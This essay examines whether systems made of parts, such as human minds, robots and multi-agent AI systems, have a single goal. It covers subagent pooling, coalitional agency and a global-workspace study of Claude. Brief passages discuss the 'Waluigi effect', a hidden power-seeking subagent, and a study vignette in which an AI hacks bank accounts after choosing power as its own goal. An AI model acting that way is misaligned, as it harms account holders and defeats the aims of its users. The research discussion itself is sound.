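Internal Family Systems, the therapy behind Sotala's model, does include somebody in charge. In *The Larger Self* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2004), Richard Schwartz, who developed the therapy, describes how he came to the idea. A client he calls Diane had a pessimistic inner voice that told her she was hopeless, and another part of her was furious with it. When Schwartz had her ask the angry part to step back, she became calm and said she was grateful to the pessimist for trying to protect her. He asked other clients which part was speaking at such moments, and they said something like, "That's not a part like those other voices are." They called it their Self.

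*All Parts are Welcome*, a training handout (Klinger, 2020), lists the Self's qualities as calmness, curiosity, compassion, confidence, courage, clarity, connectedness and creativity. The British Psychological Society's *These parts will fight to the end to protect you* lists caring and commitment instead of confidence and connectedness. Supporters of the therapy also describe the Self as a leader with no agenda of its own, except to see that every part gets what it wants.

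If the Self had no agenda, it would be closer to a selection rule than to an arbiter with its own aims. But the parts often can't all have what they want. Klinger describes a part that wants to stop a person overeating so that others will love her, and another that overeats because it believes she would otherwise be flooded with painful memories of rejection. A leader who settles this conflict must give some weight to each part, and the parts don't agree on the weights. The Self's compassion and courage also don't sound like the qualities of a neutral procedure.

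The writer David MacIver disagrees with Schwartz's clients. In *My conception of parts work* (2021) he recalls telling Sotala that "Self is a part", then restates his view without either word, in terms of "stuck modes", which are bundles of emotional reactions that feel like separate people. He thinks a person would ideally have none, but doubts that anyone could achieve this. Diane's calm could also be how she is when the angry part stops interrupting, which would make it a condition of the whole person and not a separate leader. Schwartz's cases don't settle this, because they are one therapist's reports of what his clients said. Sotala, who found the therapy very helpful, also noted how little peer-reviewed evidence there was for it.

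One of Schwartz's cases suggests that the Self does want something. Margie had been anorexic for 19 years, and a voice in her stomach told her it was going to kill her. Schwartz writes that he wasn't invested in a particular outcome for the session, but also that he wanted to help her. Once her other parts had stepped back, Margie said she wanted to help the voice. If the Self took all its aims from the parts, it would have had to give some weight to killing her.

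If the Self has aims of its own, however good, it is one more scorer, and we need to explain why the other parts let it lead. Schwartz says they come to trust it. His own inner critics used to take over whenever a client was angry with him, but they became willing to step back after seeing how much better things went when they did. This arrangement is like Ainslie's. The Self leads because the other parts expect to do better that way, and the critics could presumably take over again if things went badly.

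## When a whole made of parts can be said to have one goal

If one part of a mind leads only while the other parts allow it, its aims don't determine what the whole mind wants. Yet people say that a dieter wants to be fit, or that a household robot is trying to keep the house in order, and something must make these claims true or false. There are two standards for judging them. On the holder standard, a whole has a goal if one of its parts has that goal and directs the other parts according to it. On the pattern standard, a whole has a goal if attributing the goal to it predicts its choices, whatever happens among its parts. This amounts to taking Dennett's intentional stance towards the whole system.

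### Does a goal need a holder?

The holder standard fits the way people picture themselves. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) discussed what could go wrong when people leave clever programs to work out how to fulfil their wishes. One danger he saw was self-deception. In his view, someone who says she knows what she wants but can't quite express it is imagining that her mind contains a "pure, uncomplicated entity which has well-defined wishes, intentions, and goals", and that she only has to put these into words. Minsky thought people aren't made that way and that their goals are themselves ambiguous. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what she wanted most.

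In some systems, one part does hold the goal. When the arbiter that favoured being visible from the street won every conflict, an engineer could have found the part with that preference and, by altering it, changed nearly everything the robot did. But a part can also hold a goal that the whole doesn't pursue, as when an arbiter's preference is only one set of scores counted alongside the others. So a part's goal is also the whole's goal only if that part controls what the whole does.

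A worse problem is explaining why the part itself counts as having the goal. If it has the goal because a smaller part inside it does, the same question arises about the smaller part, and the regress begins again. Storing a description of the goal, such as the sentence "keep the house quiet", isn't enough, because a sentence in a memory that nothing consults isn't anyone's goal. It becomes one when the system acts on it, by finding quieter options as the engineer blocks the old ones. So at some level a thing must count as having a goal because of what it does, and if we accept that for a part, it is hard to see why we shouldn't accept it for a whole.

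The pattern standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Whatever a thing does, somebody can say that it wanted to do that. If two conflicting modules drive a robot into a wall, the robot would count as wanting to be there. To rule this out, the goal has to be simpler than a list of everything the robot has done and has to predict choices that nobody has yet seen.

### The same scores under different rules

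The three-module robot can meet the pattern standard without an arbiter that has aims, but whether it does depends on its selection rule. The three rules below use the nine scores that Battery, Tidiness and Security produced earlier.

| Selection rule | How the robot ranks the actions |
|---|---|
| Add the scores | Clean, dock, patrol |
| Take the highest single score | Dock, clean, patrol |
| Compare two actions at a time by majority vote | No ranking: dock beats clean, clean beats patrol, patrol beats dock |

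The adding robot's ranking predicts that it will dock if somebody shuts the kitchen door. But no component of the robot computed that docking ranks above patrolling. The comparator checked docking against cleaning, then cleaning against patrolling, and chose cleaning both times. The preference for docking over patrolling belongs to the robot as a whole and is not stored in any of its parts.

A ranking of three actions on one morning isn't much of a goal. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth action, sweeping the front hall, which takes the robot past the front door and close to its dock. All three modules score it at 6. The robot that adds the scores sweeps the hall, because the hall's total of 18 beats cleaning's 13. The robot that follows the highest single score still docks, because Battery's 8 for docking is higher than any module's score for the hall. The two robots now seem to have different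 goals. One seeks a balance among charge, dirt and security, and the other attends to whichever is most pressing. These descriptions imply what each robot will do if the engineer adds a fifth or sixth action, so they could turn out to be wrong.

The majority rule does worse with the original three actions. Suppose the robot is docked and every change of task uses some of its charge. The engineer offers it a patrol, and it goes, because Tidiness and Security both score patrolling above docking. She then offers it cleaning, and it switches again. Finally she offers it the dock, and it returns to where it started with less charge. No goal about these three actions explains why it would use charge on each of these switches. If all three actions are available at once, the robot must compare them in some order, and the last one it considers always wins. The engineer can predict all this from the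 rule, so a system can be predictable without having a goal.

Adding the hall gives the majority robot a stable favourite, though its preferences among the other three options still form a cycle. Two modules score the hall above docking, two score it above cleaning, and two score it above patrolling while the third is neutral. If somebody locks the hall, the robot goes back to circling. Whether it has a coherent aim therefore depends on its options as well as its parts.

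Some committees have no circular preferences and still have no single goal. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on how training might produce AI systems that contain several agents, discusses an example from the researcher John Wentworth. In a financial market, a trade happens only if it leaves no trader worse off, so nobody can lead the market through a series of trades that is bound to lose it money. But where the market ends up depends on who owned what at the start, so in general no single scoring of outcomes explains its behaviour.

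The robot could also work like that, changing its activity only if the change lowers no module's score. If it is patrolling, it will switch to sweeping the hall, because that raises Battery's and Tidiness's scores and leaves Security's at 6. If it is docked, it will stay docked, because every alternative lowers Battery's score of 8. It won't switch between docking and patrolling in either direction, but it isn't indifferent between them. If it were, its preference for sweeping the hall over patrolling would also make it leave the dock to sweep, and it doesn't. Its preferences have gaps. To predict what it will do, the engineer has to keep track of three goals and what the robot was doing beforehand.

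A part that produces one output is therefore not enough to give the whole one goal. *Minimum Viable Interiority*, by Ionescu, Khan and colleagues, notes that AI applications consist of distributed systems that coordinate "to give the appearance of a unified agent". The paper builds on Oliver Selfridge's 1959 model of pattern recognition, in which many small "daemons" process the same input in parallel. It adapts the model so that a selector daemon reconciles the competing outputs, and proposes that this selection produces the unity of an individual. Selection does produce a single response at a time, but the majority robot also takes one action at a time, even while it goes round in circles. An application could have a selector and still lack a goal that lasts from one response to the next.

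### Any agent can be split into others

Even when a whole has one goal, it can be hard to tell which subagents that goal comes from. An engineered robot's circuit diagram shows them, but a neural network learns its behaviour by adjusting millions of numerical connections or more. Researchers may have to infer its subagents from what the whole network does, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that this is possible.

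Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that gives docking a probability of 0.8 favours docking. They take this idea of treating predictions as preferences from active inference, a theory on which an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects. They measure how good an outcome is for an agent by the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They chose this measure because training pushes language models to give high log-probability to the text they learn from.

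Several agents combine into one by weighted logarithmic pooling:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ

Here *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the subagents' probabilities for an outcome *o*, the weights β are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and *Z* is the number that makes the results add up to 1. Since multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, pooling is similar to the robot's adding circuit. Suppose each module gives an action a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. With equal weights, the pool gives cleaning 56%, docking 29% and patrolling 15%, the same order as the total scores. Many neural networks, including language models, also end by turning scores into probabilities in this way, so wherever the scores are sums, the network is pooling.

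Lee and colleagues prove that any such agent splits into any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole, provided that the whole gives every outcome some probability and at least two of the weights are above zero. A case with two subagents shows why. Suppose the whole gives docking, cleaning and patrolling the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let one subagent be a keen docker with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and give both subagents a weight of one half. The other subagent follows by arithmetic:

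1. Square the whole's probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.
2. Divide these by the keen docker's probabilities, which gives 0.3125, 0.9 and 0.4.
3. Divide each result by their sum, 1.6125, which gives about 0.194, 0.558 and 0.248.

The whole is therefore a keen docker pooled with a moderate cleaner. But the first subagent was an arbitrary choice, and a keen patroller would have done as well:

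| | Dock | Clean | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| One split: keen docker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| and its partner | 0.194 | 0.558 | 0.248 |
| Another split: keen patroller | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| and its partner | 0.725 | 0.261 | 0.014 |

The whole's choices give no reason to prefer one split over the other. A further theorem shows that any subagents picked in advance, however strange, can be combined with others to give exactly the original whole, because the added subagents can cancel whatever the picked ones favour too much.

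A system's behaviour alone can't establish which subagents it contains. Suppose researchers claim that a language model contains a subagent that wants power, because the model's probabilities equal that subagent's pooled with those of some others. They could give the same demonstration for a subagent that wanted something unrelated, such as biscuits.

The difficulty extends to the paper's own main application. People have reported that a model is easier to turn hostile after it has been trained to be helpful. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues prove a version of it. If a pool gives more weight to a benevolent "Luigi" component while its overall behaviour hardly changes, and no component that leans Luigi's way loses weight, then some component that leans the other way must gain weight to offset this. But one can also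 split the same model into components that all lean roughly as the model does, and that split may contain no Waluigi. Lee and colleagues accept that their components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model, and treat "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names.

A stricter kind of split requires every subagent to do better, by its own measure, under the pooled distribution than under its own distribution. The keen docker and its partner fail this test. The keen docker's average log-probability falls from −0.64 under its own distribution to −1.26 under the pooled one, and its partner's falls from −0.99 to −1.27.

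With only two outcomes, two subagents that assign different probabilities cannot both gain from pooling. Each gains only if the pool gives more probability to the outcome it already favours, and the pool's probability always lies between theirs. If both favour docking, at 0.6 and 0.9, the first gains and the second loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

With three outcomes, both subagents can gain. Suppose each gives cleaning 0.90, but one gives docking 0.09 and patrolling 0.01, while the other reverses those two values. The equal-weight pool gives cleaning about 0.94 and the others about 0.03 each, and the average log-probability for each subagent rises from −0.36 to −0.32. Each gives up some of its second choice and gets more of the first choice they share. The whole is also more single-minded than either part, so its single-mindedness doesn't have to come from a more single-minded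 part.

Requiring mutual benefit rules out many ways of splitting a whole into subagents, but more than one remains. Lee and colleagues prove that a subagent's gain changes smoothly as its probabilities change, so in a pair where both gain, one can be altered slightly and the other recalculated, and both will still gain. A subagent can also gain from joining a whole while one of its own subagents loses.

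Choosing between ways of dividing a system into parts requires looking inside it. Tidiness is a real part of the robot because an engineer can unplug it and the other modules will go on scoring as before. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests a comparable test for neural networks. An animal that meets a predator may have to prepare both to fight and to flee before it knows how strong the predator is, so separate machinery for each plan could be useful. Researchers could train a network on a task in which the information that decides between two plans reaches only the last layer. If they found two complete plans in the earlier layers, they would have evidence of separate parts that doesn't depend on splitting up the final choice. They would still have to show that each part wants something. The essay questions whether the existence of subagents in the human brain is settled, and whether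 the concept picks out a real division in nature.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit notes that agents often consist of other agents, as companies consist of departments and states of citizens. He wants a general theory of such agents. He compares the present state of knowledge to what people knew about conflict before game theory, when generals and card players had many scattered insights but no common mathematics. The theory must describe wholes and parts with the same type of mathematical object. It must let them have different beliefs and goals, including goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. It must also represent intentions, not just the flow of signals.

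Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group an agent rather than several agents in one place. In practice he uses the pattern standard, asking whether treating the group as an agent helps to predict it. He is interested in cases where this helps at two levels at once.

When a critic asked about his reasons, Kulveit said he expected the first AI systems with general intelligence to be composite in about the way a single human mind is. The critic replied that a human mind is itself a poor example of an agent made of agents, that treating its parts as agents is of little use, and that the idea is far more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. The critic expected those first systems to have separate components that differ in abilities and tendencies, without any of them being much like an agent.

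The evidence from the brain gives the critic some support. The dopamine-driven gate on working memory and the neurons that detect ambiguity are separate parts with different jobs, and researchers can predict their behavior well without supposing that they want anything. Dennett's idea that neurons are selfish would support Kulveit if the evidence for it were better. The argument has to be made for each part separately, and a mind may well contain some parts worth treating as agents and many that aren't.

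The critic had also asked whether only the top agent's aims matter. Kulveit replied that the larger agent need not be the more powerful one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society consists of students and has a little agency of its own, but it is weaker than any of its members. The Society is "above" the students only in the sense that they make it up, and it doesn't arbitrate among them, so a theory of agents made of agents doesn't imply that anybody is in charge.

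Another reader offered a test that shows how members can have goals when the group has none. A choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide between two moves. If each thinks her opponent can anticipate her, tossing a coin may be the single best way to avoid being caught, so each person's choice passes the test. But the pair taken together fails it, because the result the pair liked most would always be at least as good as a random mixture of results, so the mixture is never the single best thing to aim for.

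A group may also have a simpler goal than its members do. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complicated values, so they adopt the one aim everybody can guess, which is to keep the group in existence. As minor evidence, it cites communist states that were founded on principles opposed to nationalism but soon became nationalist. This fits the conjecture, but the rulers may simply have wanted to stay in power, in which case particular people held the aim.

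If goals are patterns that help with prediction, two observers may find different patterns in the same system. *A phylogeny of agents* imagines a fully automated company run by many AI systems. An economist could describe it as a market, a neuroscientist as a system that predicts its inputs, and someone else as a single maximiser of one quantity. The essay claims that the company could be aligned with human interests on one description and misaligned on another. But the company will do the same things however it is described. If the market description implies that the company will break up when its profits fall, and the maximiser description implies that it will sacrifice some of its members to survive, then what the company does when profits fall will be evidence against one of them. If the descriptions agree about everything the company would do, it is harder to see how it could be aligned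 on one and misaligned on another.

Some people conclude that there are no facts about agency, only convenient ways of talking. In a 2026 discussion titled *Agency is not a natural kind*, a commenter argued in reply that a concept useful within science has as good a claim to describe nature as other concepts in biology do. The commenter also thought it was a mistake to focus on whether an agent's preferences are consistent enough to count as maximising a single quantity, since there are other accounts of agency. The robot that never lowers a module's score, for example, maximises no single quantity, but its behaviour is orderly and its preferences, though incomplete, are real enough that one could bet on what it will do.

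### Coalitions and their critics

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who co-wrote the pooling paper, thinks that minds are best understood as coalitions. His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* assumes that an agent's goals are themselves subagents that look after their own interests and have some awareness of their situation. It also assumes that the agent has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and that this goal must bargain with the others. Finally, it assumes that outside incentives affect the subagents' bargaining positions without dominating the outcome.

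Ngo used these assumptions to explain how goals change when beliefs do. A medieval believer might want above all to get her soul into heaven, then come to think that neither souls nor heaven exist. If her goal were completely fixed, she would have to keep working out what to do in an imaginary world where heaven existed. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or replace it with a similar one, such as avoiding torment in this life. In a coalition, the old goal may keep some influence because of an earlier bargain, much as childhood wishes still affect what adults do.

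Ngo conceded that all three assumptions are open to challenge. Saying that AI systems are aware of their situation is speculative, and saying it of their parts is more so. Training might change an AI system's goals without giving those goals any chance to bargain. And nobody enforces an agreement between earlier and later selves. He tentatively answered the last objection by saying that someone who breaks agreements with her past selves has less reason to expect her future selves to keep agreements with her, which is close to Ainslie's account of the dieter. A reader complained that the essay doesn't explain what a goal is, which is a fair objection to a theory in which goals bargain.

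*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a stricter criterion that Ngo gave its author. A part counts as a subagent only if it advances its purposes by responding strategically to its place in the wider world. By that criterion, Battery, Tidiness and Security are not subagents, since each reports on one thing and ignores the others. Even the arbiter with the microphone barely qualifies, because it would do nothing to stop the engineer from unplugging the microphone.

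In later work, Ngo objected to the usual way of merging two agents into one, which is to have the merged agent maximise a weighted average of what each wants. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and value every extra cake equally. The merged agent will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it. Alice and Bob might prefer a fair procedure, such as having one of them cut the cake and the other choose. One critic pointed out that if the merged agent always gave the cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, both could expect more cake on average than they would get alone. Ngo agreed, but replied that such a deal gives Alice and Bob reasons to lie about their costs beforehand, and gives the loser a reason to back out afterwards.

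Which of these arrangements the parts use affects whether the whole can be said to have a goal. Ngo accepted that "one cuts, the other chooses" has no beliefs or goals of its own, although Alice and Bob do. He hoped that a whole with more elaborate procedures could be said to have them. If the subagents use an internal market to bet on what will happen, its prices could serve as the whole's beliefs, and if they vote on what matters, the result could serve as its goals. But the majority robot shows that a vote doesn't always produce a usable goal. Ngo favoured a different system, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. That always gives a result, but this part of the theory is still a sketch.

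A second critic objected to the claim that agents in general are coalitions, because if every agent consists of cooperating agents, the series never ends. The splitting theorem does allow an endless series, since every subagent is itself a distribution that can be split, but this is harmless because the first agent can be understood without the later splits. The regress would be vicious if being made of agents were what makes something an agent, since no step would then explain what an agent is. Ngo avoids this by ending the series with subagents whose tasks are very small, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He thinks planning at that scale differs little from following a habit.

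The same critic pointed out that a simple chess program, which searches through possible moves and rates the resulting positions by a fixed formula, has a clear goal and no subagents. Ngo replied that a program can do without subagents when it calculates as precisely as the best chess engines do, but that in messier matters an agent needs parts that can object to a clever plan on grounds the planner doesn't share, such as a hunch that plans of this kind tend to fail. This is a reason a capable mind might have several parts that judge differently. It doesn't show that those parts must have interests of their own, since a smoke alarm also provides a check independent of the cook's judgment and has no interests.

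The critic's best example was the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float that holds it at the surface, and others form the stinging tentacles or the digestive system. They cooperate so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour by treating it as a single animal trying to catch prey. The critic concluded that the members of a very successful coalition become parts of a machine. On the pattern standard, the man o' war has one goal whether or not its members ever had several. The coalition view adds something only where the members' separate interests still affect what the whole does. An outsider could change a coalition's behaviour by offering one member a better deal, but could not influence the man o' war this way because there is nothing its float wants.

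## What AI systems with and without a central agent show

Unlike brains, AI systems have designers who can tell us whether one part is in charge. Many of these systems now contain several language models, which are programs that produce text a piece at a time. One model plans the work and gives tasks to the others, and ordinary software passes messages between them. Since we know these systems contain a clever arbiter, we can ask how much of their behavior it explains.

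### A central agent that researchers trained

In *HARNESS-RL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a central agent to answer questions that take several searches. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the system has to identify the director before it can look up the birthplace. At each step the central agent chooses whether to reason about the plan, give a task to a subordinate, or summarise the results so far. It then writes the details, such as the search terms. One subordinate searches Wikipedia and a database of linked facts, and the other composes an answer. Ordinary software, which the researchers call the harness, delivers the messages, runs the searches and ends the task.

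The researchers left both subordinates as they were and trained only the central agent. The system attempted each training question four times. A program gave each final answer a score *R* between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its words matched those of the correct answer, and compared the four scores:

*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the four scores and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. (The actual formula adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) If the scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.4 and σ is about 0.28, so the best attempt gets about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the others 0. Training then makes the central agent more likely to repeat the choices from the best attempt and less likely to repeat those from the worst. The researchers also rewarded individual steps, with a tenth of the weight.

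With a small language model as its central agent, the system averaged 47.8 out of 100 on seven sets of questions, compared with 33.6 for the best competing system. When the researchers also trained the subordinate agents, the average fell to 45.4. They suggest that training one agent keeps the overall plan consistent, while agents that change at once interfere with each other. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it, since the gap is small and joint training did slightly better on one of the seven sets.

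If a user asks why the system searched for the director first, "the central agent planned it that way" is a true and useful answer. It explains one event, as Sober thought a clever little man could, but not why the central agent plans towards correct answers at all. The explanation for that lies in the training, which used a scoring program that compares words and has no information about films. If the researchers had rewarded wrong answers, the same training would presumably have produced a central agent that planned skilfully for wrong ones. So the system meets the holder standard, because one part has the goal and directs the others by it, but the training explains why that part has the goal, without a further arbiter.

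The central agent also had an internal conflict. A sound decision to run a search may come with a badly worded query, and ordinary training then weakens both because it treats everything the agent wrote as one piece. Jiang and colleagues measured which layers of the network respond most when it chooses an action and which respond most when it writes the details, then applied the corrections for each kind of decision mainly to the layers that respond most to it. This raised the average score from 46.2 to 47.8 but lowered the score on two of the seven sets. The conflict arises during training, not while the system is answering a question, but it shows that a central agent isn't automatically unified. The researchers reduced the conflict with a fixed procedure, so they didn't need a second agent to arbitrate inside the first.

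### Who is in charge of the phone?

A system can have a central agent that does much less than run everything. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe one that operates an Android phone for its user. Its designers built it from five language-model agents and several fixed programs, which divide the work as follows:

1. The Planner splits the user's request into an ordered list of subgoals.
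2. The Orchestrator keeps track of which subgoals are finished.
3. The Contextor captures the state of the phone, including what is on the screen.
4. The Cortex decides what to do next, or proposes that a subgoal is complete.
5. The Executor turns the decision into commands, and a fixed program runs them in order and stops if one fails.
6. Another fixed program checks the list of subgoals. It then continues, calls the Planner again, or ends the task.

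The designers call the Cortex the central decision agent. To find out which agents needed a strong language model, they tested the system on 90 tasks, varying which agents used one and which used weaker, cheaper models.

| Agents using the strong model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All of them | 78.9% |
| Only the Cortex | 79.4% |
| None | 10.0% |

Most of the competence that the strong model adds is therefore in the Cortex. But the Cortex doesn't choose the subgoals or make the final decision on whether they are finished. The user supplies the goal, the Planner breaks it into subgoals, and a fixed program ends the task. Different parts of the system thus supply the competence and unity of aim that people usually expect from a single arbiter, and the Planner does its part well even with a weak model.

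A strong model was also not enough by itself. When the designers gave all the work to one agent with nearly all the same aids, it completed 53.3% of the tasks, about 26 percentage points less than when the work was divided. The designers think an agent does better when it doesn't have to keep track of the plan, the screen and a long record of past actions at once. An arbiter may therefore make worse decisions if it also has to do all the other work.

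The system also contains something close to Minsky's B-brain. A fixed program records each combination of screen and action. If the Cortex keeps repeating the same action on the same screen, the program adds a warning to the Cortex's input. If it detects another loop before the phone reaches a new screen, it marks the current subgoal as failed, which forces the Planner to make a new plan. So a program that doesn't understand the task can overrule the most capable agent in the system. The program detected a loop 43 times in 232 attempts, but the system completed 80.0% of the tasks without it and 79.4% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The program may add little because the Cortex's instructions already tell it to watch for repeated failures.

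A part's name doesn't establish that it is in charge either. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, report that developers often end up with "pseudo-orchestration", in which an agent called the orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a plan that the others could carry out. In their own system, a language model draws up a chart of tasks and their dependencies, and a fixed scheduler carries it out. The software asks the user for permission before any high-risk operation. If the language model plans to empty an inbox by deleting everything in it and the user refuses, the system as a whole will tidy the inbox only in ways the user allows, although the planner had no such limit. Inferring the system's goal from its planner alone would therefore be a mistake.

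### A shared workspace inside one model

A single language model has no component that its designers labelled as central, but training might still have organised its layers around one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a structure of this general kind in Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic. They took the idea from Bernard Baars's 1988 theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes work separately and mostly unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

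A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. It passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it, and the final list determines which word the model is likely to produce next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the ideas that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They calculated how a slight change to the list at a middle layer would alter the final lists, both at the same place in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

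*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*]

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the list at layer ℓ and position *t*, *h*_final,*t*′ is the final list at the same position or a later one, and E is the average. If researchers multiply a middle list by *J*_ℓ and read the result as though it were a final list, they get a ranking of words. Because of the averaging, a word ranks high if the list would tend to make the model say it in many contexts, not only this one.

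In one test, researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps in 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

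They also tested whether different processes could use the same idea. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent accordingly. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, which the model may handle elsewhere.

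Much of what the model does bypasses these representations. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in them while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. They also removed the ten strongest word components at each position across a range of layers. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but with the strongest version of this removal it got almost none of the two-step questions right. Anthropic's summary calls this a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which is rather too broad. The model did much better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps, because it then had less to hold internally.

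Typically, only about 25 word components were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the lists. This is good evidence that a small part of the model's internal activity matters a great deal for reasoning with ideas the model has not written down, but it doesn't settle whether that part decides anything.

### A noticeboard or a judge?

In one of the experiments, the model did something that looks like making a decision. The researchers showed it a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, and reply with one letter. In the happy version, "repeat" was prominent in the middle layers, and the model answered A. In the sad version, "switch" was prominent, and it answered B. When the researchers swapped "repeat" and "switch" between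 the two versions, both answers flipped.

This shows that the contents of the workspace determined the answer, but not that the workspace chose it. Earlier layers may have computed that a happy outcome calls for repeating, and later layers may have turned "repeat" into "A". If somebody changed the household robot's label from "clean" to "dock" on its way to the wheels, the robot would go to its dock, but this would not show that the label had been making the robot's decisions. The experiment is consistent with the workspace being a noticeboard on which one process posts a result for others to use. A judge would have to do more than make a result available.

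Another experiment tested how a model resolves a conflict between two interpretations. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a numerical blend of two names and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. So the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. Either a contest like the one between the robot's modules or a specialised component could produce this result. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

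A judge's view should also affect the outcome. Sometimes the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that it picked an option the model would normally reject. The word "BUT" then appeared among the workspace representations, but this objection didn't lead the model to go back and argue for the other option. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the workspace. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. The workspace can therefore carry an aim that affects behaviour, but in this case the aim came from the people who chose the principles.

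Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, to comment on the finding. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call it a landmark and connect it to Dennett's "fame in the brain", which needs no inner judge. They note that, unlike a brain, the model has no body, keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, and largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace. They think the 25 components probably amount to far fewer separate ideas, perhaps about six.

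Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who work on whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report, and they find strong support for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, whose current contents affect what enters it. The strongest is that the stream also connects separate specialised modules, as in the original theory. They find some signs of a unified stream but are not convinced, partly because nobody has yet explained how information gets into the workspace. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, and the two groups might have little influence on each other. The method also selects representations for their effect on later words, so it isn't very surprising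 that they are influential. If these doubts are justified, the model may have many small workspaces and no central one.

Even a single unified workspace wouldn't provide a single aim. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with its earlier version, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The earlier version already had a workspace, but as Butlin and colleagues describe the results, its contents took different points of view at different times. Further training made them reflect the assistant's point of view, including its reactions to a user's message while it was still reading. The researchers offer this interpretation tentatively, but it suggests that the workspace came first and that later training gave it a steady point of view.

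### One AI system or two components

People can judge a system's actions differently depending on whether they describe it as one agent or several. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave volunteers in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user. In one version, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI also sets its own goal, because it wants power and infers that money would help. The volunteers rated how much each party caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100.

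Other volunteers read the first two versions with the AI split into a language model, which turned the user's request into steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. The average ratings were:

| Version of the story | User (one AI) | AI | User (two components) | Language model | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and method | 82.0 | 62.2 | 88.7 | 51.8 | 56.7 |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses method | 50.9 | 79.5 | 25.0 | 68.7 | 78.4 |
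| AI chooses both | 48.0 | 78.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

When the AI chose the method, splitting it into a language model and a tool halved the user's rating, although nobody had told the volunteers to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. Carro and Lagnado also report that the split made the AI seem less of a cause, but they compare the unified AI's rating of 79.5 with only the language model's 68.7. The tool's rating was 78.4, almost as high as the unified AI's, and the user's rating fell far more than the AI's.

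The number of parts may not be the only reason. The two-component story describes in detail how the language model planned the steps and directed the tool, so readers may have had a stronger impression of the machine's initiative. Adding a negligent developer to the story also lowered the user's rating, which suggests that another party can have this effect even if it isn't part of the AI. Also, the volunteers who read about one AI and those who read about two components took part in separate studies.

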